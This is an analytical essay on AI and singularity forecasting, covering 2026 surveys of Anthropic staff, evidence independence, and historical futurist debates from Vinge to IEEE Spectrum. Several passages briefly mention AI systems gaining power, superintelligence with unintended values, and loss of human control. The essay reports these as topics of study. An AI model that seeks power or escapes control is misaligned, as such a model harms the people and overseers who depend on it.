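In October 2026 Anthropic compared the expectations of its own staff with those of the public. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* reports that 1,334 employees and a representative sample of 10,980 American adults answered survey questions in August. Among the staff, 91 percent expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of the public. In a second survey of the public in September, 44 percent expected this. Staff expected AI to be able to do 75 percent of their work by 2030, while American workers expected it to be able to do 28 percent of theirs.

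According to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*, about a quarter of Anthropic employees and a similar share of the public thought that AI could already design, carry out and publish a scientific study as well as a qualified professional. But nine in ten employees expected AI to manage such a study alone by 2027, compared with 38 percent of the public. Between 19 and 40 percent of the public, depending on the task, thought AI would never be able to do that task, compared with at most 2 percent of employees.

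Privileged access to new models may help explain the gap, although TecnoAndroid argues that it can't, because the gap would then also appear in opinions about the present. An employee may judge "current AI" by the products on sale but base her forecast on an unreleased model she has used. IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查* lists access to unreleased models among the possible causes, along with larger budgets for AI tools and the public's greater share of manual and service jobs, which AI is slower to take over.

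Anthropic's employees may also be biased. They chose to join a company that expects powerful AI soon, they work with colleagues who agree, and the company's value depends on the forecast. Their answers are useful because they see new systems early, but are much weaker as independent evidence of whether the company's forecast is right.

### Forecasts that are right but early

Three predictions about machine intelligence came true, but decades late. In 1957, Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would be chess champion within ten years, which took until 1997. Their prediction that a computer would prove an important new theorem also took about forty years if the Robbins conjecture counts, an algebra problem that a program solved in 1996. It took nearly seventy if the theorem must be as well known as the problems AI solved in 2026. A machine passed Turing's test about 25 years later than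 he expected.

The date is harder to predict than the direction because it requires more knowledge. To get the direction right, Simon needed only to see that chess programs were improving and that nothing in principle would stop them, but the date also depended on how much they still had to improve and how fast they would do it. If he had judged the speed correctly but underestimated the remaining improvement by a factor of four, he would have predicted ten years instead of forty.

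A missed date should still reduce confidence in a theory. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60 percent chance that superhuman machines arrive by 2030, a 30 percent chance that they arrive later and a 10 percent chance that they never do. If 2030 passes without them, the chance of a later arrival rises to 75 percent and the chance that they never arrive rises to 25 percent. A later arrival is still the more likely outcome, but "never" is two and a half times as likely as before. A forecaster who moves the date back after every miss without becoming less confident is ignoring this evidence.

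Recent forecasts have sometimes erred in the other direction. In 2023, the researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues expected AI to write a bestselling novel about twenty years before it could solve a long-standing problem in mathematics. They even expected machines to be able to do every task before AI could solve such a problem, which is impossible if solving it counts as a task. AI solved a Millennium Prize problem less than three years after the survey.

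The 2026 panel made a smaller mistake of the same kind. The median expert expected the best AI system to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Eighteen days later, METR reported 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The survey also closed months before the autumn's mathematical results, so its long-range forecasts may already be out of date.

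#### What a calibrated forecaster would say

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she gives a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time. Nobody can check this for a single event such as the arrival of human-level AI, but the panel is now collecting many shorter-term forecasts about AI that can be checked. If a forecaster's short-term forecasts turn out well, readers can trust her long-term ones a little more.

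Good forecasters also change their minds. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks several people who have published repeated forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who helped write the scenario *AI 2027*, moved their dates for AGI later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. Such revisions are reasonable if the evidence changed, but their current dates will probably change again.

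The experts' overall figures are a reasonable starting point for the panel's definition: about 20 percent by 2039, 40 percent by 2050, 60 percent by 2065, and a 20 percent chance that it won't happen this century. The recent underestimates justify moving some of that probability earlier, but not all of it, because the definition covers every non-physical occupation and current systems still fail at many long, untidy jobs. A calibrated forecaster would therefore give a substantial chance to both the next fifteen years and dates after 2065, rather than name a single year.

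She would also give separate odds for autonomy, which these dates don't cover. The 2023 survey came closest to covering it with a list of eleven traits that some leading AI systems might have in 2043. The median answer was below an even chance for only one trait, taking actions to gain power.

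## Whether the lines of evidence are independent

People who expect machines to overtake humans usually cite expert forecasts along with the growth of computing power, comparisons with the brain, long-run patterns in history, the performance of current AI systems and the speed-up of AI research. They argue that so many separate lines of evidence can't all be wrong. This argument is good only if the lines could be wrong independently of one another. If several rely on the same source, an error in that source could affect them all.

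### What agreement is worth

Suppose someone gives the claim odds of 1 to 9, or a 10 percent chance. She then learns three facts, each three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. If the facts are independent, each one multiplies her odds by three:

1/9 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 3

Odds of 3 to 1 are a probability of 75 percent. But if all three "facts" rest on a single fact, she should count it only once:

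1/9 × 3 = 1/3

Odds of 1 to 3 are a probability of only 25 percent.

The lines of evidence are independent if, whether the claim is true or false, learning one does not change how likely the others are. If they are independent, a reader can combine them by multiplying their likelihood ratios.

Most real cases fall between these extremes. If the second line of evidence overlaps with the first and multiplies the odds by only 1.5, and the third multiplies them by only 1.2, the probability is 37.5 percent. Tracing shared sources gives a rough idea of the overlap for the singularity, but nobody can measure it this exactly.

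### Hardware, brains and history

The comparison with the brain and the growth of computing power are two steps of one argument, because predicting a date requires both a target and a trend. Independent evidence makes a conclusion more probable, but each extra step an argument depends on makes its conclusion less probable. If the trend has an 80 percent chance of continuing and the estimate of the brain has a 70 percent chance of being about right, the predicted date has only a 56 percent chance of being about right.

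Kurzweil presented the milestones in his charts of history as the combined evidence of 15 independent sources, but at least three of them were not independent of the others. The data came from Modis, who rejects Kurzweil's conclusion. Modis has explained that he collected 14 lists. The biochemist Paul Boyer sent him one without dates, so Modis added them himself, and another consisted of Modis's own guesses. The other 12 lists strongly influenced both. Kurzweil then added a fifteenth, which was an average of 13 of the others and so contained no new information.

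Even the 12 sources vary in quality. Only Sagan's calendar covers the whole period with dates, and one list was a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online. Modis has an interest in discrediting Kurzweil, but he is easier to believe here because he is admitting faults in his own data.

The same data also support opposite forecasts. Modis fitted two curves to the amount of change that each milestone brought. The exponential curve predicted new milestones in 2009 and 2015 and infinite change by about 2023, while the S-curve predicted the next milestones in 2033 and 2078. The S-curve fitted slightly better, though Modis called this a weak argument for it. Boyer expected the next milestone to be human devastation of species and the environment, followed by the disappearance of humans.

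Panov's list seems to provide the independent confirmation that Kurzweil's sources lack. Korotayev (2018) reports in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* that 27 of the 30 works Panov consulted were in Russian, and that Modis had used none of the 30. Yet the two fitted dates are only two years apart.

The two lists differ most about the distant past, however, and the fitted date depends mainly on the last few milestones, which nearly coincide. Both lists have a milestone in 1950, and the next one comes in 1991 on Panov's list and 1995 on Modis's. In the fitted formula, the gap between two milestones is about half the time from the earlier one to the final date. A gap of 41 years after 1950 therefore puts that date at about 2032, and a gap of 45 years puts it at about 2040, regardless of the earlier milestones. The agreement mostly shows that two people writing in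 the early 2000s saw the previous half-century similarly.

Korotayev also points to von Foerster's population formula, which reaches infinity at almost the same time. Population figures come from different records, so they add more evidence than a second list of milestones does. But farming and industry appear among the milestones and also caused much of the population growth, so the two curves partly describe the same events.

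### What surveys inherit

Fisher and Severini argue that expert surveys are less independent of the older arguments than they look. They divide the debate into "transformationalists", who think AI will soon match people and transform society, and "skeptics", who doubt it. Strong transformationalists such as Kurzweil consider the change inevitable, while weak ones such as Bostrom consider it probable. Strong skeptics such as the philosopher Margaret Boden see little value in predicting technology so far ahead. Weak skeptics such as Modis also make long-range predictions, but they use different curves from the transformationalists.

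In their account, the two camps disagree about three questions that technical knowledge can't settle: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can predict technology, and whether technological growth will speed up, stay steady or stall. An AI researcher asked when machines will surpass human intelligence has to make assumptions about all three.

Fisher and Severini apply this to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom set aside the arguments of Vinge and Kurzweil and used surveys of experts to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. But ideas about the singularity were common among AI researchers by then, so Fisher and Severini think the experts' answers probably reflected those ideas. If so, Bostrom's use of the answers reintroduced Kurzweil's assumptions with the authority of science. They add that most of the replies came from conferences that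 the survey's creators had run.

This is a plausible account of that survey, but Fisher and Severini don't show what the respondents had read or why they chose their dates. If the respondents took their belief from Kurzweil, that doesn't make it wrong, but their answers add nothing to his own arguments.

One could reply that researchers also see progress for themselves, including which experiments failed last year and which problems turned out to be easy. The large surveys of published researchers give this reply some support. Their forecast date for human-level machines moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, just after chatbots had improved dramatically. Inherited ideas alone would not explain such a sudden change. Those researchers were also divided over the argument for an intelligence explosion, so they were not simply repeating the whole case for the singularity.

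To the extent that researchers moved their dates because of impressive new models, the survey repeats the evidence from those models and shouldn't be counted as a separate line of evidence. It adds only what researchers know beyond the published results, and most respondents said they had not thought a great deal about the question.

Beliefs about the future also affect the other trends. Fisher and Severini note that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has written of a "Moore's Law for everything", and that people who think powerful AI is inevitable have a strong reason to race for it. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars on chips and data centres in the hope that the time horizons on METR's chart will keep rising. Forecasts therefore help raise money for the chips used to train the models. The resulting progress is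 real, but the trends could all slow together if investors lost confidence.

### Benchmarks that several lines share

The performance of current systems and the pace of AI research don't depend on any chart of history. Errors in Modis's list of dates, for example, would not affect whether a computer-checked proof is valid.

The lines of evidence partly depend on each other. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic rests on an index of benchmark scores, so if benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do, they could distort both the benchmark evidence and this estimate. A constant exaggeration would not affect the estimate of speed, because adding the same number of points to every model's score leaves the slope unchanged. To produce a false acceleration, the exaggeration would have to grow, for example because companies train each new model more heavily on the kinds of task in the tests.

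Epoch AI found an acceleration on three of four measures, but noted that all three concentrate on programming and mathematics, which companies have deliberately targeted. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than three independent confirmations would be. METR found that the maintainers of software projects would reject about half of the AI-written fixes that pass the automatic tests in one popular benchmark.

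Similar indexes can contain different information. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd compares Anthropic's index with Epoch AI's and guesses that Anthropic's includes more coding and agent tasks and that advanced mathematics has more influence on Epoch AI's. He could not get a clear explanation of the difference.

Several well-known forecasts also share one set of measurements. Naam points out that the scenario *AI 2027* and other charts of a coming singularity often use METR's time horizons, which can be very imprecise. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours. An error in that estimate would carry over into every forecast that used it.

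OpenAI's record of pretraining loss is a better check on METR's study of Anthropic, because it comes from a rival company and training a model to pass exams would not directly improve the loss. Both sources show faster progress in 2026. They overlap somewhat, since OpenAI measured loss on its own code and the benchmarks also rely heavily on coding. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI admits that it had little text to test on, and the shape of the curve may also reflect a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how the models divide text into tokens. OpenAI attributes most of its acceleration to causes other than automation, so its record supports METR's finding of faster progress much more than METR's view that AI is the main reason.

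### Companies with an interest in the answer

Much of the best evidence comes from companies whose value depends on what it shows. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that Anthropic invited METR to examine its data while preparing to sell shares to the public. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, but AI companies give it free use of their models. It also works alongside people who expect rapid change, and the group that wrote *AI 2027* has its office one floor above.

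These connections are a reason for caution, but they don't show which way the figures are biased. Fast progress attracts investors, but it also brings calls for regulation and can trigger a company's own safety commitments. METR concluded that the risk report Anthropic published in August had understated the acceleration. METR's staff had not expected to find a marked speed-up, so wishful thinking probably doesn't explain their result.

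The more serious problem is that companies choose what outsiders can see. Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence and had not released some of the models that METR studied. The commentator Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could still argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump in an otherwise steady trend. Unreleased models rule out that argument, but outsiders can't test them.

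Estimates from staff don't solve this problem. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered Anthropic employees' answers very weak evidence, partly because the employees had put little effort into them. METR (2026) cites two earlier reports of self-reported productivity gains, of about fourfold and twofold, and notes that both reports urged great caution in interpreting the figures.

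Public contests let outsiders check the results. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per attempt to improve on the volunteers' work. GPT-5.5 made training about 1 percent faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 percent, while the apparent gains of two older models were random noise. METR estimated that people spend roughly $2,500 on each 1 percent gain, but considers that figure very uncertain.

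This result is much weaker than what Anthropic's staff report. The two are compatible because the AI models in the contest worked alone on a program that volunteers had already made very fast, while most of the speed-up at Anthropic comes from AI assisting researchers. The contest models were also older than the ones behind Anthropic's latest figures.

Measured performance adds the most new evidence, especially where the results hardly depend on a company's honesty. Anyone with a computer can check a formal proof in Lean, and events decide who wins a forecasting contest. The pace of research adds the next most, because it is the only direct test of whether AI helps to improve AI, but outsiders have to take more of it on trust. Surveys add a little. The brain comparison and the milestone charts add very little after accounting for the hardware trend and the way people remember history.

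### The same test for the sceptics

Sceptics also argue that growth follows S-curves, that research brings diminishing returns, and that earlier forecasts failed. These arguments seem to confirm one another, but some of them use the same cases. Moore's law is one of Modis's S-curves and the best-known example of ideas getting harder to find. The slowdown in population growth is Modis's model of natural growth, the basis of Alexander's argument that the singularity was cancelled, and part of Korotayev's reason for expecting change to slow.

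Modis's own work contains an example of false confirmation. He used the lifetimes of Microsoft's Windows operating systems to estimate that their development would end by the late 2020s, and noted that this matched his estimate for the end of Moore's law. But he had obtained the Moore's law date by requiring his curve to level off by the late 2020s, so the match is not evidence about computer chips.

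The arguments from S-curves and diminishing returns also both depend on AI developing as earlier technologies did. Human researchers produced nearly all the growth in the historical data. If AI systems can do the research themselves, and their number and skill grow fast enough, both arguments could fail for the same reason.

The record of failed forecasts depends less on this assumption, because anyone can check whether a forecast came true by its date. But the record is mainly evidence that people predict dates badly, and it doesn't show whether machines will surpass human intelligence later than predicted or never. It may also overlap with the evidence for diminishing returns, since some forecasts may have failed because the problems got harder as researchers worked on them.

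Objections to the claim, like evidence for it, count for less when they overlap. Suppose the person who reached 75 percent then hears two objections, each twice as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. Independent objections would lower her probability to 43 percent, but two versions of the same objection should lower it only to 60 percent.

The most independent sceptical evidence comes from economists who measure research and productivity directly. Fisher and Severini cite work suggesting that slow innovation in one industry holds back others that depend on it, a finding that doesn't rely on fitting an S-curve. Garicano and Imas study AI research itself, so they don't have to assume that it resembles farming or chip design. But they need some measure of AI progress to calculate what each gain requires, and a flaw in the capability indexes could distort their result as well as METR's.

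## How futurists received the claim

Futurists were arguing about the claim long before most of this evidence existed. The fullest early record is a symposium that Robin Hanson organised in 1998 because he thought conversations about the singularity were too unfocused to test the idea properly. Hanson writes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version of the idea. Thirteen did, including Hanson, and Vinge answered them. Good, Moravec, Kelly and Szabo were invited but did not comment. Two weeks of open discussion followed in September on the mailing list of the extropians, who hoped to overcome ageing and other human limits through technology.

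That November Chislenko (1998), one of the commentators, announced that the magazine *Extropy Online* had published the collection. Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013) reprinted eight of the comments under the same title, *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept*.

Vinge remarked that most people he had talked to doubted that a machine could ever match a human mind, but the thirteen commentators objected most often to his claim that nobody could know what would happen after superhuman intelligence arrived.

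### Whether the aftermath is unknowable

Vinge wrote that the singularity puts "an opaque wall across the future". He thought people would understand the minds that came after the singularity about as well as goldfish understand people.

Nick Bostrom, then a doctoral student, separated three claims in Vinge's idea of the singularity: that technology will advance extremely fast, that machines will become superintelligent, and that nobody can predict the result. Vinge believed all three, but Bostrom could not tell whether all of them were part of the definition. If the first two came true and people could still predict the result, it would be unclear whether the singularity had failed to happen or had happened but Vinge had misdescribed it.

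Bostrom particularly disliked making unpredictability part of the definition of the singularity. Someone who believed nothing could be known about the world after the singularity would have no reason to try to make it go well, because she could not predict the effects of her actions.

He also predicted that a superintelligence would spread through space at a large fraction of the speed of light. If several independent agents were competing, he expected economics to explain part of their behaviour. He thought a superintelligence would have no reason to change its most basic values, so people could work out roughly where the world was heading from the values its creators gave it.

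The last prediction depends on the creators giving the machine the values they intend. Bostrom allowed that they might make a serious mistake and fail to do this. His later book *Superintelligence* treats such a mistake as very hard to avoid. If he is right, knowing the creators' intentions is not much help in predicting the machine's values.

Michael Nielsen, a physicist, thought Vinge set too high a standard for prediction. He argued that a person only has to consider some outcomes more likely than others. Nobody was certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole in 1996, but the information available beforehand made it very likely. Nielsen added that the laws of physics would restrict a superintelligence. It almost certainly couldn't send signals faster than light, and it couldn't build a device that copies unknown quantum states. Physicists discovered the second limit only in 1982, using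 facts they had known since the 1920s, so he expected existing theories to imply more limits that nobody had noticed yet.

Hanson argued against the goldfish comparison that goldfish fail to understand people because they cannot think abstractly at all, while people can and also have sciences of the mind, so they should be able to grasp in general terms how a more capable mind works. He expected the view ahead to fade into a "fog of possibilities", as views of the future usually do, rather than end at a wall.

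Hal Finney, a programmer, argued more modestly in the mailing-list discussion by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) that even insects predict people well enough for some purposes. A butterfly treats a person as a large animal to avoid, which is often correct, and lice and cockroaches have done well living around people. People might likewise predict the few things about superhuman minds that affected them directly, although insects did not foresee insecticide.

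Anders Sandberg, a Swedish futurist, warned that saying nobody can predict the world after the singularity ends all inquiry, just as some religious believers end it by calling an event the will of God. Hanson and Damien Broderick, an Australian writer, both quoted this warning. Sandberg also thought the idea made people feel helpless. Hanson complained that many of Vinge's admirers regularly rebuked anyone who tried to analyse what would follow the singularity, and he asked Vinge to rebuke them in return.

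Vinge conceded the main point. He restated his position as two claims, that superhuman intelligence was plausible within a few years of further progress, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. His intuition still favoured the stronger version, but he had come to think that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person, with an enormously better unconscious supplying its intuitions. He also said speculating about such minds would be a matter of life and death if the change came slowly enough for people to influence it.

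On 7 September Hanson wrote that he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", though for some reason Vinge still liked the word. Nine days later he gave up trying to hold a focused debate. As far as he could tell, Vinge's concept amounted to "big changes will come when we get superhumans" and did not include Vinge's dramatic opinions about the date and the speed.

Hanson and Bostrom made the stronger case here, but the milder claim has held up well. The AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a small example. Mathematicians could establish that the proof was correct and foresee some of its consequences before any of them fully understood it.

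### Rival scenarios in 1998

The commentators also disagreed about how the change would happen. Hanson and Max More doubted that it would be sudden, and More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". Gregory Benford, a physicist and science-fiction writer whose comment Nielsen reposted to the mailing list, thought most of humanity would not take part. He observed that a simple "resistive term" removes the singularity from any equation. For example, a quantity x that grows at the rate x² becomes infinite in a finite time, but with a resistive term, at the rate x² − r·x³, it levels off at 1/r, however small r is. In Benford's scenario, the resistance came from power failures, shortages and the anger of those left behind. Vinge replied that superhuman minds would probably soon have their own infrastructure and not depend on anyone else's.

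Sandberg thought it unlikely that one group could get so far ahead that it dominated everyone else, because technology spreads through trade, publication and imitation, and because a small group lacks specialists in all the fields it would need. The United States was the first to build nuclear weapons but could not stop others from following. Swedes in the 1980s called the mobile phone the "yuppie's teddy bear", but by 1998 so many of them owned one that it was no longer a sign of wealth.

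Nielsen questioned whether superintelligent machines would want to dominate. He argued that people and bacteria can both be called the dominant species on Earth, and each mostly leaves the other's niche alone. Vinge liked the comparison and suggested that the machines might prefer to live on the surface of a neutron star, though second-rate superhumans might still be stuck on Earth with us.

Two contributors to the mailing list defined the singularity in ways that made it either past or impossible. Damien Sullivan argued that it had already happened, in the sense that companies and markets do things no single mind can grasp. Michael Lorrey thought it was a horizon that moves away as people advance, so they would never reach it. Vinge answered that a child is in a sense only an enhanced embryo, but that the change is too great to describe as the embryo moving along to better things.

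#### Vinge's case against himself

Vinge was less certain of the singularity than his reputation suggests. In mid-September he ranked the possibilities. He put a very sudden takeoff first, but second came no singularity at all, because people would never learn to manage the complexity of large programs. He called the reason "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". It holds that the best achievable effectiveness of software, S, rises only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware, H:

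S = a · log H

Under this rule, every doubling of hardware adds the same amount to the effectiveness of software, so if hardware improves exponentially, software improves at a constant rate. Vinge did not assert that the rule was true, and admitted that he had not said how to measure the effectiveness of software.

He would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint if programmers kept engineering systems in which they specified every step, and on the singularity if they turned to unpredictable, biological methods for the most powerful machines. He thought that ten or fifteen years later the best systems might be easiest to describe in animal terms.

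That sign has appeared, a little late. Developers now train their leading models instead of specifying each step, and a model can give different answers to the same question. This is a good reason to think that software complexity will not be the obstacle Vinge feared, but it is not evidence for a sudden takeoff, which he had ranked first.

#### Yudkowsky's certainty

Eliezer Yudkowsky, still in his teens, had none of these doubts. He wrote that the singularity happens to every intelligent species that does not destroy itself first. He also said he thought he could produce a superhuman intelligence within five years if he had as much computing power as a human brain and a project the size of the Manhattan Project. His T-shirts read "Singularity 2005", which he called a target, not a prediction. He would choose the singularity over humanity if he had to.

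Yudkowsky defended this choice by arguing that if moral questions have true answers, a more intelligent being is more likely to find them and act on them. But Bostrom, in his comment in the same collection, thought it a mistake to expect a being to adopt a worthy goal just because it is intelligent enough. He said a superintelligence might care only about making as many park benches as possible. Yudkowsky later abandoned his early view and became one of the best-known campaigners against building superintelligence.

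### Professional futures studies

The claim also reached professional futurists. John Smart's Acceleration Studies Foundation treated it as a subject for research, and *The Futurist*, the magazine of the World Future Society, twice covered it at length. The academic journal *Futures* published its own debate in 2003.

James John Bell's article in the June 2003 issue of *The Futurist*, reproduced on the site Writings by Ray Kurzweil, was partly a warning. Bell found no concise definition of the singularity, but he gave Kurzweil's and one he attributed to extropians, "the singular time when technological development will be at its fastest". Unlike Kurzweil's, the extropian definition implies that development will slow afterwards, so even Modis could accept that there will be a singularity of this kind.

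Bell was more concerned about the technologies that might lead to the singularity. Unlike bombs, engineered organisms and microscopic robots might copy themselves, and they would be hard to recall. He cited the computer scientist Bill Joy, who estimated a 30 to 50 percent chance that humans would go extinct around the expected time of the singularity. Bell objected that debate about the consequences had stayed within business and the technology industry, with environmental concerns marginalized.

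#### The debate in *Futures*

In *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, published in *Futures*, Bostrom (2000) argued that machines might well surpass people within fifty years, that the consequences would be immense, and that the possibility therefore deserved serious attention. His argument did not depend on a singularity, which he mentioned only as something other authors had speculated about. He saw no clear way to tell whether AI research would run into diminishing returns. Part of his case was that once one machine of human ability exists, another costs little more than the hardware it runs on. He also insisted that such machines would be more than tools, because they could make plans and act on their own initiative.

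The journal published the paper in 2003 with five commentaries, and Bostrom replied in *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously*. Ellen Jenkins thought he had confused progress on the limited problems that AI researchers study with progress towards an autonomous superhuman mind. She was also astonished that he considered it trivial to connect a computer to the world with cameras and robot arms, when human experience depends on culture and emotion. Bostrom answered that people with severe sensory or motor disabilities still develop normal minds, so a narrow connection to the world must be enough. Language models have since acquired wide abilities mostly from text, which supports him, but the long struggle to build useful robots shows that connecting a computer to the world is not trivial.

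Jenkins also suggested that people might differ from thinking machines in being able to "just be". Bostrom replied that he had several gadgets in a box under his bed that did exactly that.

The sociologist Steve Fuller accepted that machines might outsmart people but doubted that this would matter much. He thought the course of history was determined by knowledge that a large number of reasonably well-off people can use, rather than by elites. He would take Bostrom more seriously if superhuman computers would be available to ordinary middle-class people around the world. Bostrom thought even a few such machines could have large effects, for instance by inventing things that others could mass-produce. Fuller's objection has become less pressing since ChatGPT gained tens of millions of users within months of its release in 2022, because capable AI reached the middle class well before anyone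 had built a superintelligence.

Jerry Ravetz, a philosopher of science, said that anyone who knew how often computer systems break down would soon lose the fantasy of ever-smarter machines. This is the objection Vinge called Murphy's Counterpoint, and Bostrom answered it much as Vinge had. Bostrom argued that a brain works even though its parts are unreliable, so programs modelled on it could tolerate errors that would stop a conventional program.

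Rakesh Kapoor, by contrast, did not dispute the forecast but found it undesirable. He called AI "value-less and soul-less" and asked whether it would help the 1.2 billion people living on less than a dollar a day. Bostrom replied that this set a very high standard, since even slight help with poverty or war would be hugely valuable. He fairly answered the demand that AI solve everything, but Kapoor also asked who would benefit, and on this Bostrom only agreed that the world's inequalities were tragic. The fifth commentator, Graham Molitor, accepted Bostrom's main points.

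#### Kurzweil and his critics in *The Futurist*

*The Futurist* returned to the subject in March–April 2006, when Tucker's *The Singularity and Human Destiny* introduced an article by Kurzweil and comments by four other writers. Kurzweil defined the singularity as a period of change so fast and far-reaching that it would alter human life irreversibly. He expected machine intelligence to be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than unaided human brains by 2100. He said people should still regard it as human, because human civilisation would have produced it and its design would include a copy of the human brain.

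J. Storrs Hall, a nanotechnology researcher, thought Kurzweil was too cautious. Kurzweil expected engineers to learn how to build a mind by scanning brains in the 2020s. Hall predicted that they would manage without the scans, and that programs able to learn for themselves could easily arrive within a decade. He was right that engineers didn't need the scans, and the breakthroughs in training neural networks came within that decade.

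Hall was also more worried than Kurzweil, who hoped that a machine modelled on the brain would share human morals. A machine built by a shortcut, without modelling the brain, would lack that protection. Hall pointed out that companies already relied on decision software that no manager understood, and that it was a short step to software that made more profitable decisions than the managers did. He defined the singularity as the point at which greater intelligences control so much of what affects people's lives that people can't predict what happens next. Unlike Kurzweil's definition, this includes a loss of human control.

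Smart agreed with Kurzweil about computers but not about biology. He saw nothing that would let people exceed the natural limits of the human body, and thought that by the time they could, they would have more interesting options. He thought the future could be predicted, at least for many trends in computing. He wrote that people were "selective catalysts, not absolute controllers" of the process, and should study it so as to guide it as well as they could.

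Broderick feared that if tiny factories could make anything almost for free, well-fed young men with nothing meaningful to do might turn to gang warfare, and any child or psychopath might be able to make weapons.

Richard Eckersley, an Australian wellbeing researcher, asked why anyone should want this future. In his surveys over the previous decade, only a fifth to a quarter of young people believed in the kind of technical solutions to human problems that Kurzweil proposed, and about three-quarters thought science and technology were alienating people from one another and from nature. Health and happiness, he wrote, come mainly from close relationships and a sense of meaning. He also argued that people had never decided it was humanity's destiny to fill the universe with intelligence.

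Kurzweil replied that Eckersley had romanticised the past. He pointed out that people two centuries ago had no antibiotics and no understanding of sanitation. He also claimed that life expectancy was then in the thirties even excluding infant deaths, which is wrong, because people who survived childhood could often expect to live to about sixty. He argued more convincingly that telephones and the internet help people stay close. But Eckersley was asking what people want, and Kurzweil did not address the surveys.

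### Rejections in *IEEE Spectrum*

In June 2008 the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* published a special report on the singularity, with more sceptics than believers among its contributors. When it announced the report, the magazine complained that the debate was too rarely a real argument and focused too much on avoiding death.

In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher of science at Darmstadt, rejected the premise that technology is accelerating. He compared his own life with that of his grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s. She saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and the computer, and child mortality in industrial countries fell by 80 percent in her lifetime. Nordmann, born in 1956, had mainly seen computers improve. He attributed the steep rise in productivity since 1750 to the spread of capitalism, which creates new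 markets and divides labour more finely, and he did not think this was the same as technical progress.

Nordmann also criticized forecasts made by extrapolation. In 2002 people could send a computer 2 bits a minute through a brain interface, and four years later they could send 40, or five letters. Enthusiasts concluded that the interfaces would be as fast as speech by 2020. At that rate of growth, the speed would have reached 100 letters a minute in 2010 and 2,000 in 2014, far faster than speech. Nordmann thought the enthusiasts had ignored the exhausting concentration that the method required. He was right about the forecast, but engineers found ways around some of the difficulty. In 2023 two American teams reported implants that let paralysed patients communicate at 62 and 78 words a minute, up to about half the speed of conversation.

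Nordmann also explained why such forecasts went unchallenged. When an electronics engineer works with a physiologist, each has to take the other's claims on trust, and both want to believe their joint project will succeed. He feared that debate about imaginary technologies would distract people from the problems of real ones.

The example of his grandmother is a good answer to Kurzweil's claim that everything is speeding up, though any such comparison depends on which inventions a writer chooses. The example hardly affects Good's argument. A reader signing as TomC pointed out beneath the article that a history of acceleration is only supporting evidence, and that what matters is whether anyone can build an AI that improves itself.

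Gordon Moore, after whom Moore's law is named, was another sceptic. According to Stanford University's *The Naïveté of "Exponential" Growth* (2010), he thought a singularity would probably never occur, because the human brain is so complex and because a self-improving machine would need more than "just the intellectual capability". In 2005 he had said that even Moore's law could not last, given "the nature of exponentials". His opinion carries weight on chips, but his argument about the brain relied on the same difficulty as Allen and Greaves's complexity brake, and engineers have since avoided much of that difficulty.

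Other contributors to the report took the singularity to mean mainly the uploading of human minds into computers. The science journalist John Horgan argued that neuroscientists had no idea how a brain produces a conscious mind, so nobody could soon copy one. The neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi expected conscious machines eventually. They proposed testing a machine for consciousness by asking it to describe what is happening in a picture, which no program could then do well. Today's models do this routinely, and few people conclude that they are conscious. A machine could outthink people without being conscious or containing an uploaded mind, so none of these arguments applies to a claim about what machines can do.

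### The comparison with religion

Horgan concluded more harshly that the singularity is "a religious rather than a scientific vision". He borrowed the novelist Ken MacLeod's joke that it is "the rapture for nerds", a reference to the moment when some Christians expect Jesus to take the faithful up to heaven. IEEE Spectrum's *Waiting for the Rapture* opened the special report with the same comparison and traced belief in the singularity to an old longing to escape death.

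Believers in the claim were the first to compare it to religion. In 1998 David Brin, a physicist and science-fiction writer, placed Vinge in a tradition he called "techno-transcendentalism", the hope of reaching a higher existence through knowledge and skill instead of prayer. His earlier examples included Marxism, Freudian psychology, eugenics, nuclear power too cheap to meter and the space colonies of the 1970s. Clever people had put their faith in each of these, often with some contempt for the society around them. Broderick regretted that the predicted dates fell so close to those of the superstitious, and More saw Christian hopes for the end of the world in the idea.

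Brin nevertheless thought a singularity highly likely. He wrote that weapons of mass destruction were spreading so fast that people needed to grow wiser quickly to survive, and that the alternative was "simply too awful to accept". His argument gives a reason to hope for a singularity but not to expect one, so it is a good example of the habit he had just described.

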